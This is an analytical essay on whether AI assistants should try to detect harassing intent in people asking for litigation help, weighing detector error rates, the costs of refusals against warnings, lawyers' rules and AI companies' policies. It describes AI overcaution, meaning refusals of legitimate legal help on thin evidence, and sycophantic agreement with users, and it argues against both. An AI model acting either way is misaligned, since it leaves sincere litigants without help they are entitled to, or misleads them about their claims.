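Most safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, but not whether it correctly infers why the user is asking. However, two recent studies show how models behave when the right answer is less obvious.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that the most informative test items are those that a model passes about half the time. They built sets of such items for four abilities, including refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals. Each of nine reference models answered each item 40 times, and an evaluator marked every answer as a pass or a fail. They then fitted a standard formula from educational testing:

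Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and one whose ability is two units above it passes about 88% of the time.

Repeating each item matters for litigation requests because a single test can't show that a model sometimes helps a tenant and sometimes refuses the same request. But an item can be difficult in this sense without being ambiguous. The researchers make items harder by adding complicating features, such as a role-play frame, to a plain request that may be clearly harmful. In the deposit case, the request is plain and harmless, and only the user's reason is in doubt.

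Evaluators who mark each answer as a pass or a fail must also decide how to count clarifying questions. If the assistant asks the tenant why he turned down the $1,800, an evaluator has to count that question as either help or refusal, unless the test has a separate mark for it.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, shows how much such scoring choices can matter. He asked four models, all since succeeded by newer ones, to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time when Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals, but only 56.8% when he counted only full refusals. The figure fell because GPT-5.2 often declined part of a request and helped with the rest. An assistant that declines to draft one abusive motion but drafts another would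 also be partially refusing, and its response could be counted either way.

The models predicted themselves well in clear cases and badly where their behaviour varied. Overall accuracy ranged from 80% to 95.7%, but for requests that a model refused sometimes, it was only about 56% to 79%. Gondil also measured sensitivity, which separates real discrimination from a general tendency to predict refusals:

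d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it wrongly predicted it would refuse. The function z converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. GPT-5.2's d′ was 2.4 overall but about 0.5 for requests it usually answered and sometimes refused. At a d′ of 0.5, a model that predicts half of its refusals also wrongly predicts refusal for about 31% of the requests it answers.

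These figures measure a model's knowledge of itself, which should be easier to acquire than knowledge of a stranger's motives. They also show that a model's stated confidence isn't always reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it gave its highest confidence rating, but GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80% of its mistakes. A provider that wanted its assistant to act only on confident judgments about harassment would first have to check that the model's stated confidence predicts its accuracy on that task.

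### Who might look hostile

Wording alone can change how a model responds. Gondil tested several paraphrases of each request and found that the two Claude models behaved consistently 87% to 89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 75% of the time. He did not vary dialect or add personal details. But if a harmless change of phrasing can turn help into refusal, people who write in a regional dialect or a second language, or while distressed, could be treated differently for the same request.

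There is little evidence on particular groups. In the refusal experiment by Holmov and colleagues, changing the user's apparent gender from female to male had barely more effect than a random change. That is mildly reassuring about gender, but they tested one small model on requests that it refused 98% of the time anyway. Their 13 attributes included hostility, which pointed in nearly the same direction as bad intent, but not dialect, disability or mental illness.

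People with disabilities have particular reason to worry about bias in these estimates of intent. A model trained on opponents' descriptions of litigants could treat mentions of an impairment as signs of revenge, as Nippon Life did with Graciela Dela Torre's. Someone in a manic episode may send long, urgent messages at four in the morning about a real grievance, such as a landlord keeping their deposit. To measure such bias, researchers could change only the dialect of a conversation, or add only a sentence about a diagnosis, and compare the model's estimates of intent before and after.

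### What a test of this task would need

None of these three studies was designed to test requests for litigation help, so they don't measure how accurately a model detects harassing intent. They also didn't ask models to judge whether a legal claim had merit, which should be easier to test because judges eventually rule on claims. Researchers could show a model a complaint, ask it to predict the ruling on the motion to dismiss, and compare its prediction with the actual ruling. They would have to use rulings made after the model's training and separate dismissals on the merits from dismissals for a defect such as lack of jurisdiction. Even a model that did well on this test could be wrong about claims that depend on the opponent's evidence, such as the landlord's photographs.

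The hard part of inferring motive is finding conversations in which the user's motive is known. Researchers could invent users and write their motives into the chats, but detectors trained on such data may fail on real conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained detectors on prompts in which users stated their attributes outright. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A detector that recognises an invented tenant who says he wants to ruin his landlord could likewise miss a real one who mentions in passing that he turned down the money he was offered.

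Real conversations would avoid that problem, but people don't always know or admit why they are suing, and the rulings on disclosure give them a reason to keep their chats private. A fair test would also need many conversations that contain no evidence of motive. When a tenant asks only for a complaint about an $1,800 deposit, the accurate answer is that nobody can tell why he wants it, and a model that confidently calls him either sincere or a harasser is guessing.

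## How often would a detector accuse a sincere litigant, and what would that cost?

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how accurate a detector of harassing intent would need to be. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests for litigation help, and 100 of them come from users with harassing intent, a base rate of 1%. The detector flags 80 of those 100 requests, but it also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 requests from sincere users.

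The detector flags 575 requests, 80 from harassers and 495 from sincere users. The provider could truthfully say that the detector catches 80% of harassers and clears 95% of sincere users, even though about six in seven flags are false positives.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

p = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here p is the probability that a flagged request comes from a harasser, b is the base rate, s is the share of harassers' requests that the detector flags, and f is the share of sincere requests that it flags. Because most requests are sincere, lowering f increases p far more than raising s does. If the detector caught all 100 harassers but still flagged 5% of sincere requests, p would rise only to about 17%. If it caught the same 80 but flagged 1% of sincere requests, it would produce 99 false positives and p would be about 45%, so more than half of the flagged requests would still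 be sincere.

A developer can't get from 5% to 1% just by making the detector stricter, because a stricter detector also misses more harassers. The right setting can also be hard to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector of AI-written text that flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from one California county, depending on its settings. The researchers adjusted their detectors using court papers that cited invented cases, where they could be confident that AI was involved, but no similar collection exists of requests whose motive is clear.

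### Why a second sign adds less than it seems to

A provider could wait for two signs before it acts. Suppose 80% of harassers and 5% of sincere users show the second sign, the same rates as for the first. If the signs are independent, 64 of the 80 flagged harassers also show the second one, but only about 25 of the 495 flagged sincere users do. About 72% of the requests with both signs would come from harassers.

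Independence means that a sincere user who shows the first sign is no more likely than any other sincere user to show the second. That is implausible for a stated wish to punish, repeated suits against one opponent, and a return to decided matters, because one sincere belief can produce all three. If the tenant who lost her case over five weeks without heating believes that the judge ignored her evidence, she will probably be furious with the landlord, sue him again and raise the same five weeks.

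If 40% of the sincere users who show the first sign also show the second, and the figures for harassers stay the same, there are 198 false positives instead of 25. Only about 24% of the requests with both signs then come from harassers. The second sign still helps, but much less than the simple multiplication suggests.

A second sign adds more evidence of harassing intent if sincere anger doesn't also cause it. For example, anger about the deposit doesn't explain why a tenant would turn down the full $1,800 so that the landlord has to keep paying a lawyer. Two scores from one model may also be less independent than they look, because an angry opening message could influence how the model interprets everything after it.

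### What the base rate might be

The 1% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. The table keeps the detector's success rate with harassers at 80% and changes the other two numbers.

| Base rate | Flagged requests that come from harassers, if the detector flags 5% of sincere requests | The same, if it flags 1% of sincere requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
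| 5% | 46% | 81% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |

Official lists of vexatious litigants are the closest thing to a public count, but a poor guide to the base rate. Florida's list had 233 entries in March 2025, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). Those entries covered only 116 people, because some had several orders against them and one man had 11 findings. The Texas list has about 400 people, including a judge, according to The Texas Lawbook.

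California's list is longer, and the people on it are harder to count. The Judicial Council of California's *Vexatious Litigant List* (2024) is 69 pages long, but it has separate rows for aliases, companies and case numbers. One woman has 23 rows, all with the same date in January 2009.

These lists also accumulate names over decades. The California list still includes orders from 1991. The Texas Office of Court Administration, which keeps the Texas list, can't remove a name until a court cancels the order (*List of Vexatious Litigants Subject to a Prefiling Order*). Many people on the Texas list have prison numbers, and prisoners are unlikely to ask a chatbot for help.

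The lists miss some harassers. A harasser on his first lawsuit usually won't appear, and a court workgroup in Florida suspected that many more people qualified for that state's list than were on it. The lists probably also include some people who never meant to harass anyone, because courts don't always consider motive.

The number of users is also missing. Suppose 200,000 people in Texas ask one assistant for litigation help in a year. If the 400 people on the list were the only harassers and all of them used it, they would be 0.2% of its users. If the courts had found only one harasser in five, the figure would be 1%. Only the AI companies could supply the real number of users, and even they would have to guess how many harassers the courts had missed.

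The lists of vexatious litigants are growing faster than they used to. Law360 reports that California had already added more than twice as many people in 2026 as in all of 2022, and that Texas had added nearly three times as many. Florida's additions rose tenfold. But the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-128* (2025) had widened the definition of a vexatious litigant to cover family cases, small claims and some probate disputes, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. The Senate's companion bill also proposed counting losses over seven years instead of five, and letting judges find someone vexatious for repeated misconduct in a single case. When the definition has widened, a jump in the number of names is weak evidence that more people are suing out of spite.

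California's increase is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the base rate has risen. Federal cases by self-represented litigants grew by nearly 80% in Shah and Levy's data. If state courts saw similar growth and the share of these litigants who are vexatious stayed the same, California's additions would nearly double without any change in people's motives. Judges who feel overwhelmed may also impose restrictions sooner.

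People who deal with the worst cases may overestimate how common they are. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court rulings on AI errors, said many of the self-represented US litigants whom judges had fined over their use of AI were also vexatious. His database had at least 24 such fines between mid-2023 and March 2026. Judges chose to punish these litigants, so the pattern may not hold for people who ask an assistant how to get a deposit back.

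The base rate for requests can also be much higher than the base rate for users. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a harasser, but he makes 20 requests while everyone else makes one. Harassers would then account for about 2% of requests, though only 0.1% of users. This makes detection look easier, but sincere users who make many requests are more likely to be falsely accused. If a detector has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sincere request and its mistakes are independent, a sincere tenant who makes 20 requests during her case has a 64% chance of at least one false accusation. In practice the mistakes would probably cluster, with some tenants flagged repeatedly because of how they write and others never flagged.

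A provider can raise the base rate by checking only users who are more likely to have harassing intent. Perhaps 10% or more of users who upload an order restricting their filings have such intent, so a much smaller share of the users flagged by the same detector would be sincere than if it checked everyone who asks about a lawsuit.

### AI-drafted complaints and first-time filers

*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson, gives a reason to doubt that chatbots have mainly helped serial litigants sue more often. If they had, AI drafting might itself be a useful sign of harassing intent. The study examined self-represented complaints in two large groups of federal cases, civil rights and a broad category called "other statutory", and linked 12,451 of them to official records of how each case went.

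Cohen-Sasson could not tell who had used AI, so the study scored each complaint on three features that are more common in AI-written text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flagged complaints that scored above a threshold set using complaints from before ChatGPT. Some people wrote that way before chatbots existed, so the flag is only a rough guide to who used one.

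Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court's form, 79.4% of the AI-flagged ones came from first-time filers, compared with 70.2% of the others. A detector that treated AI drafting as a sign of serial litigation would be wrong, because the AI-flagged complaints were less likely to come from repeat filers.

Cohen-Sasson identified first-time filers by matching plaintiffs' names within the sample, so someone who had sued ten times in state court, or in another kind of federal case, would still count as a first-time filer. Two people with the same name could also be counted as one repeat filer. Both percentages are therefore unreliable measures of who has sued before. These errors would explain the gap between the two groups only if they affected AI-flagged complaints differently from the others, which is possible but not obvious. A repeat filer may also have had several real disputes.

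Courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. These figures exclude cases that were still open, including many recent ones. Most of the difference was in a catch-all category that doesn't give the reason for the dismissal. The AI-flagged cases were dismissed more often even though their complaints contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.01 per 1,000 words against 4.40.

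A newcomer who files a polished complaint and loses early looks more like a sincere person with a weak claim than a harasser. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may agree too readily with users and make weak claims feel justified. A detector trained to treat dismissed complaints as suspicious would flag people whom an assistant had encouraged to sue.

### What a sincere litigant can lose

A false positive may do very little harm. If an assistant wrongly refuses to draft a complaint over an $1,800 deposit, the tenant can write it herself, ask a friend or use another assistant, and she may still have years left to sue.

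A false accusation does much more harm when time is short. Suppose the same tenant faces eviction and must file a response by Friday. She asks for help on Thursday night, calls the landlord a crook and mentions that this is their third case. If the assistant takes her for a harasser and refuses, she may miss the deadline and lose her home without a judge hearing her defence. A person whose disability benefits have stopped may also have limited time to appeal. Later proof that the detector was wrong won't necessarily reopen either case.

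Many of these people have no lawyer to ask instead. Researchers use the term "justice gap" for the difference between the civil legal help people need and the help they can get. Refusals by an assistant would widen that gap for people who turned to the assistant because they couldn't get help elsewhere.

The gap doesn't only affect the very poor. Federal courts can waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and *The New Pro Se* found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. So some of the new plaintiffs could perhaps pay for an hour of a lawyer's advice if an assistant refused them. But the filing fee is $405, according to The Decoder, and someone who can pay that may still be unable to pay a lawyer for a whole case.

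Amr Abouelmagd's ChatGPT-assisted custody case shows how a successful litigant could look like a harasser. A detector that counted filings against an ex-wife might well have flagged him. In December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court issued an order in his favour that, according to Bloomberg Law, looked like any other routine denial of an emergency motion. Such orders seldom give reasons, so this one isn't evidence that ChatGPT's drafting won the case, and he might have won without it. But nobody could have known from the number of his motions that he had a position a Supreme Court justice would leave standing.

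Refusing to help most self-represented plaintiffs could deprive some of them of a settlement or a win, even though they usually lose. Cohen-Sasson found that plaintiffs won only 6.4% of the AI-flagged cases that ended in a judgment for one side or the other, and 8.4% of comparable unflagged cases, a difference that could easily be chance. These percentages leave out settlements, which is how many plaintiffs get paid. The number of plaintiffs who win also rises if more people sue and the share who win stays the same.

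Sometimes a refusal would save a sincere person the $405 fee for filing a claim that was bound to fail. An assistant can also save her the fee by explaining why the claim will fail, without accusing her of anything. If the assistant refuses to help and she files anyway, the court may receive a worse filing. Judge James Boasberg, who heads the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., told Law360 that AI had made self-represented plaintiffs' papers somewhat more coherent, though also longer.

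A false accusation also hurts the person accused. Someone who has lost a job or a home and worked up the courage to challenge it learns that a machine has classified her request as malicious. She may believe it and give up a good claim.

### What a harasser can cost other people

When a detector misses a harasser, the opponent pays first. The available figures don't separate harassers from sincere AI-assisted plaintiffs. Kristin White, a lawyer who defends employers, told Strom that a case against a self-represented plaintiff can cost about 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim, because these plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence. Minh Vu, who defends businesses against disability discrimination claims, described much worse cases, which she called "scorched-earth" lawsuits, in which her opponents sometimes answered her filings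 within an hour. Both lawyers see disputes serious enough for a company to hire a large firm, so their experience may not apply to a landlord with one angry tenant.

Courts can order a plaintiff to pay the opponent's legal bills, but the award may cover only part of them. Strom describes a man who claimed the rights to single-character web addresses such as "a.com" and sued the organisations that run the internet's naming system. A federal judge found that he had litigated in bad faith, filing duplicate motions and invented citations even after apologising for earlier ones. The defence lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for their time on this, and the judge awarded a little over $66,000. The man appealed with a 456-page opening brief, most of it copied from his earlier motions.

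He had also said he was training five other people to use AI to sue the same organisations. If that was true, he wanted to multiply the organisations' burden, which is better evidence of harassing intent than the length of his brief. But he had believed for years that he owned those addresses, and he may have hoped more lawsuits would finally get him them.

A lawsuit burdens an opponent with more than legal bills. A landlord with an open lawsuit may have trouble selling the building or getting a loan, and no fee award makes up for what a woman goes through when a violent former husband keeps suing her.

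Frivolous filings take up court time that other people need. In July 2026 a Florida appeals court ruled on an appeal by a woman named Gouldy, who had sued the lawyer representing her opponents in an estate dispute. After two earlier warnings about frivolous filings, she had raised fifteen issues and cited a nonexistent case. The judges wrote that checking AI-generated papers "consumes valuable time that could be better spent on other cases", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Considering Whether Litigant Should Be Barred from Further Self-Represented Filings* (2026). They added that any arguable point she had was "swamped by the sea of frivolous arguments", so the volume of her filings may have hurt her as well.

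The wider burden is real but hard to measure. In a survey cited by the Florida Senate, 18.2% of judges in the state's higher trial courts and 14% in its county courts estimated that improper litigation took up more than a tenth of their work. The survey predates much of the growth in AI drafting, and "improper" covers hopeless claims as well as malicious ones. In New Jersey, the chief federal judge told Law360 that self-represented cases had risen by more than 80% since 2024, while the number of judges and staff had not grown. But Boasberg said he had not noticed a significant increase in self-represented cases on his own docket, although such cases had doubled across his court since 2019.

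The harm from harassing lawsuits counts in favour of acting on a detector's flag only to the extent that the assistant's response would prevent it. A harasser whom an assistant refuses can still write his own motions, as harassers did before chatbots, though more slowly.

### When acting on a flag does more good than harm

These costs can be combined into a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a user has harassing intent. If the assistant acts and he is a harasser, it prevents harm B to the opponent and the court. If it acts and he is sincere, it does him harm C. On average, acting does more good than harm if

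pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

Only the ratio of C to B affects the answer, so let B, the harm that refusing a harasser prevents, be 1, and suppose that C, the average harm of refusing a sincere user, is 4. Most sincere users who were refused would lose little, but the average would be 4 if one in ten lost a home or a claim worth 40 and the rest lost nothing.

A refusal is then justified only if p exceeds 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. With the first detector, p is 14%, which is far too low. Refusing all 575 flagged requests would prevent 80 units of harm and cause 1,980. p is also too low with the detector that has a 1% false positive rate (45%) and with two independent signs (72%).

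For 80% of its flags to be correct, a detector that catches 80 of the 100 harassers could wrongly flag at most 20 of the 9,900 sincere requests, or about one in 500. The models Gondil tested could not predict even their own refusals that reliably.

A warning is different because it does little harm to a sincere user. Suppose the assistant says that filing a motion only to run up the other side's costs can lead to a penalty, and then drafts what the user asked for. A sincere user loses a moment and may feel slightly insulted, so let C be 0.03. The warning will deter some harassers, though not most, so let B be 0.3. The threshold is 0.03 / 0.33, or about 9%, and a user with a 14% chance of being a harasser is above it.

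| Response to a flag | C | B | Threshold | Justified at 14%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.03 | 0.3 | 9% | Yes |
| Refusal | 4 | 1 | 80% | No |

The case against refusal is much more robust than the case for a warning. If 14% of flagged users are harassers, a refusal would make sense only if it saved the opponent more than six times as much harm as it caused a sincere user, contrary to the assumption that the user has more to lose. But if the warning's harm rose from 0.03 to 0.05, perhaps because it sounded like an accusation, its threshold would rise to just over 14% and the warning would narrowly fail to meet it. It would also fail if the base rate were below about 0.6%, because too few of the people who received it would be harassers.

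If sincere users find the message useful, C is zero or less, and the assistant doesn't need a detector. A note that the loser may have to pay the winner's costs could help the first tenant decide whether to sue, so an assistant could give it to everyone.

The right values of C and B also depend on the request. Refusing to write a motion that a judge has already denied five times harms a sincere user far less than refusing to write her first response to an eviction. A provider that used one threshold for both would refuse too few repeat motions or too many eviction responses.

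The rule should also account for harassers with good claims. A tenant with a clean checklist who sues out of spite may still be owed his $1,800. If a refusal stops him from suing, the landlord avoids a legal bill but also keeps money that isn't his. B should therefore be lower for a user with a strong claim than for one with a baseless claim.

### Can the user simply go elsewhere?

Users whom one assistant refuses can often open another, so a provider could argue that C is far too high. But this also lowers B, because harassers can switch too. If half of all refused users found the same help elsewhere in time, C and B would both fall by half and the threshold would still be 80%.

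Harassers may also be more willing to look for help elsewhere. Someone who wants his landlord to pay a lawyer for a year has decided to put in the effort, and the refusal has taught him what not to say next time. A sincere tenant may assume that the assistant knows the law and that she has no case. If half of the sincere users but 90% of the harassers found help elsewhere, C would fall to 2 and B to 0.1. The threshold would rise to about 95%, so the objection would make refusal harder to justify.

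The argument works only if the alternatives differ. If the major assistants used similar detectors, they would probably all flag the tenant who swore about her landlord, and she would run out of assistants to try before Friday. Harassers would also have fewer places to go, so B would be higher. But each company would have to set its threshold on the assumption that some of the users it refused could not get help from another assistant.

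### The opponent's consent

A more serious objection is that the opponent never agreed to this. The user chose to use the assistant, and the company makes money from him. The landlord has no part in the chat and may not know it exists. The rule weighs his losses against the user's gains, so it lets a company help people harass a few strangers if it also helps many sincere people.

The landlord's lack of consent is a good reason to take his losses seriously, but it doesn't justify refusing everyone who might be a harasser. The law can fairly make people answer weak claims without their consent, because a court has to hear a claim before it can know that it is weak. A sincere tenant hasn't agreed to lose her home because other people misuse lawsuits, either. If an assistant wrongly refuses to help her, a landlord who kept her deposit without a good reason may benefit.

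The opponent can also ask the judge to dismiss the case, penalise the plaintiff or restrict the plaintiff's filings. This protection is slow and incomplete, as the $66,000 award shows, but a user can't ask a judge to step in when an assistant refuses to help her.

Someone who finds this unconvincing can give the opponent's losses more weight. If they count three times as much, B for a refusal rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold falls from 80% to about 57%. A refusal is still not justified at 14%. The opponent's losses would have to count about 25 times as much to justify one.

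A man with a protection order against him who wants to sue the woman it protects could do her far more harm than a legal bill would. If he uploads the order and says that the lawsuit will force her to see him again, p is also far above 14%. The same rule that protects the angry tenant then favours refusing this man, because he has stated his purpose and the woman who would suffer if the assistant helped him by mistake is already in danger.

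## What should an assistant do when the signs appear?

Lawyers have long had to deal with clients who want to use a court to hurt someone. Their professional rules are a useful starting point, although an assistant can't simply copy them.

### What a lawyer may not do for a client

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of lawyers in the United States, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states adopt with their own changes. Four of these rules are relevant here.

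| Model Rule | What the lawyer must do | In the deposit dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Bring or defend a claim only if it has a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. A good-faith argument for changing the law is enough. | She can sue over the deposit with one text message as evidence, but not under a law that doesn't exist. |
| 4.4(a) | Avoid any step that has no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone else. | She can't summon the landlord's customers, who know nothing about the carpet. |
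| 1.2(d) | Refuse to help with conduct she knows is criminal or fraudulent. She may still explain its legal consequences. | She can't help the tenant fake a photograph, but she can tell him what happens to people who do. |
| 1.16 | Withdraw if continuing would break the law or the professional rules, and take reasonable steps to protect the client when she goes. | She gives the tenant notice, returns his papers and leaves him time to find another lawyer. |

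Under Rule 3.1, a lawyer considers the merit of a claim, not the client's motive. In 2002 the ABA deleted a sentence from the rule's official comment that called an action frivolous if the client mainly wanted to harass or maliciously injure someone. Purpose does matter under Rule 4.4(a), which applies to each step in a case. A lawyer could therefore represent the spiteful tenant with the clean checklist, because his claim is good, and still refuse to file motions that only run up the landlord's bill. An assistant also works on one document at a time, so it could help with the claim and decline to draft those motions.

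The comparison between a lawyer and an assistant fails in other ways. A lawyer can question her client at length, read the lease and call the landlord's lawyer. Since 2023, Rule 1.16 has expressly required her to inquire into the facts of each case she takes. She must be honest with the judge and can lose her licence. An assistant has no licence, and it has only the information the user gives it or that it can look up.

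Once a lawsuit has begun, a lawyer often needs the judge's permission to withdraw, but an assistant can stop helping in the middle of a conversation, even an hour before a deadline. Someone who loses a lawyer may be able to hire another, but many people use an assistant because they couldn't get a lawyer. Because an assistant also has worse evidence of the user's intent and no duty to help the user through the transition, it should be slower than a lawyer to drop a whole case.

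### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed defaults that included assuming the best intentions and asking clarifying questions when necessary. In the February 2025 version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also wanted models to work out the user's goals and give critical feedback where appropriate. An assistant that followed this guidance would draft the angry tenant's complaint, ask what he wanted from it and tell him that one text message is weak evidence.

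The Spec is harder to apply to a user who has admitted a bad purpose. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a rule from the same version against facilitating or encouraging "illicit behavior". The rule clearly covers helping a tenant fake a photograph. Filing a sixth motion to run up his landlord's costs would violate Rule 11(b) in federal court but would not ordinarily be a crime, and it is debatable whether "illicit" covers a breach of court rules.

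OpenAI's general goals give some guidance where its rules are unclear. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that the preamble should help resolve ambiguities in the rules, and the goals in its *Model Spec* (2025) include preventing serious harm to users or others. A landlord's bill for answering one pointless motion may not count as serious harm, but a violent man's fifth lawsuit against his former wife probably does. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of what ChatGPT will do.

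OpenAI sets rules for customers in a separate document, *Usage policies* (2026). The version effective from 20 November prohibits "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" but doesn't specify when a lawsuit counts as harassment. A user who drafts a threat to a landlord's family plainly breaks the rule, but it is much less clear that someone who brings a sound claim out of spite does.

Two other rules in that policy affect harassing litigation. Customers may not automate legal submissions that materially affect a person's rights unless a human reviews them, so they can't let an AI agent file motions unattended. This limits the number of filings without requiring anyone to guess at motives. Customers also may not use OpenAI's services to classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits. A legal aid company that built a detector of harassing intent on OpenAI's models might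 violate that rule, although it doesn't restrict OpenAI's own monitoring. People can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced its policies wrongly, but a tenant whose response is due on Friday probably can't wait for the result.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, then choose the response that would work best across the whole group. Most people who ask for a complaint over an $1,800 deposit want the money, so Claude should write the complaint. Anthropic counts assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a failure, but it also treats clear ill intent as a reason to withhold help that Claude would normally give. Like the threshold rule for acting on a flag, this approach weighs the effects of a response on sincere users and on harassers. Anthropic leaves Claude to estimate how many there are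 of each.

### Did OpenAI ban legal advice in October 2025?

Nippon Life alleges in its complaint that OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice for the first time. If so, an assistant would have had a reason from that day on to turn away every self-represented litigant, whatever their motives.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) did take effect on that date. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, OpenAI's terms barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", including legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

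The restriction was probably not new. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes archived screenshots from March 2025 that showed the same restriction. In its changelog, OpenAI doesn't mention a new ban and describes the October revision as a move to a "universal set of policies" across its products.

Nippon Life could still be partly right. The changelog also shows that OpenAI had added guidance for particular services in January 2024. If the restriction in the March screenshots applied only to developers who built products on OpenAI's models, merging the policies would have extended it to ordinary ChatGPT users. The screenshots prove the restriction was already there, but they don't show whether it applied to someone in Dela Torre's position.

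OpenAI has since narrowed the clause. The November 2026 version prohibits building or offering AI tools that give *others* tailored advice without a licensed professional, so it doesn't cover a tenant who asks about her own deposit. Customers also may not claim that the AI holds professional credentials. A white paper from NCSC proposes a similar rule, which would allow companies and non-lawyers to give legal help as long as they don't present themselves as lawyers. Under the current policy, a request for legal help is not in itself a reason to refuse, so the assistant has to consider what the user intends to do with the help.

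### Asking what the user wants

The mildest response is to ask what outcome the user wants. A good lawyer would ask any client, "What would have to happen for you to call this finished?", and asking it doesn't accuse anyone. An assistant needs almost no evidence of harassing intent to ask this, because the answer affects the draft. For example, a tenant who wants her $1,800 may need a demand letter before a lawsuit.

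Questions can still do harm. If the response is due in the morning, three rounds of questions could make the tenant miss the deadline and lose her home, so the assistant should draft first and ask while she reads. She may also be wary of writing down her feelings about the landlord in a chat that a court could order her to disclose. Asking can reveal the intent of people who haven't thought about what they want or don't mind admitting it, but a harasser can lie, so it misses most people who are hiding something.

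The best evidence on how people feel about such questions comes from research on people who use chatbots for mental health support. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, and then interviewed 16 of them. Several users described refusals based on a misunderstanding. One had mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, when two hadn't before, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor.

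The users wanted a chance to explain before the chatbot refused. One suggested that the chatbot repeat back what it thought he meant and ask if that was right. Another had asked for help during an online quarrel and felt "kind of betrayed" when the chatbot refused, because he had expected it to be on his side. A tenant who has just described how his landlord cheated him might react the same way.

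A professional in the study explained that clinicians assess the risk of suicide by asking whether the person has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means. Their concern rises with each yes. An assistant could treat litigation requests similarly. It could ask a question when the user expresses a hostile wish, give a warning when the user's plan depends on the expense to the opponent, and decline to write a particular document that would carry out the plan.

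These findings apply only partly here. A clinician's questions protect the person who answers them, whereas questions about harassing intent protect the opponent, so the user has less reason to answer honestly. The sample was also small, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal. The researchers took their example refusals from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly described bad experiences. Even so, users rated the refusals 3.64 on average, slightly below the middle of a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Tang and colleagues collected people's preferences and did not test whether clarifying questions led to better decisions.

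### Telling the user where he stands

An assistant can also give a candid view of the claim, even without signs of harassing intent, because a sincere user needs the assessment most. It can tell the first tenant that her text message helps, that photographs of a burned carpet would probably defeat her claim, and that $1,200 would be a good settlement. It should also say what would change its mind, such as a witness who saw the apartment on the day she left.

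The same answer makes an assistant less useful to a harasser. He doesn't need to win, so hearing that his claim is weak may not stop him. But a candid assistant won't invent grounds for a motion that has none, and a judge can more easily reject and penalise a motion with no arguable ground.

Chatbots often fail at this because they agree with users too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who received agreeable answers became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers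 more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

The experiments measured what people said they would do about personal conflicts, not whether they sued or settled. But the effect is worrying for a tenant deciding whether to accept $1,200. If a chatbot assures her that the landlord is entirely in the wrong, she may turn down a good offer and keep filing, and by the end of the year her record may look like a harasser's. Companies also have a commercial reason not to fix the problem, since users prefer the flattery.

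Agreeing too readily and refusing too readily are different faults, and fixing one can make the other worse. Wang and colleagues measure them separately. They use a pool of 1,500 basic requests to test for over-refusal. For sycophancy, they combine 1,080 basic requests with persuasive rebuttals and follow-up messages to test whether a model keeps to a correct answer under pressure. A furious tenant who is wrong about the law would test for both faults at once. The assistant has to help with his complaint despite his tone, and keep telling him that the law he relies on doesn't exist, even if he keeps arguing.

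OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Many requests to reopen a case contain such a premise. For example, a tenant may write that the judge "never ruled" on the heating when the order he uploaded includes a ruling on it. If the assistant drafts the motion on that premise, it fails him, whatever his motive.

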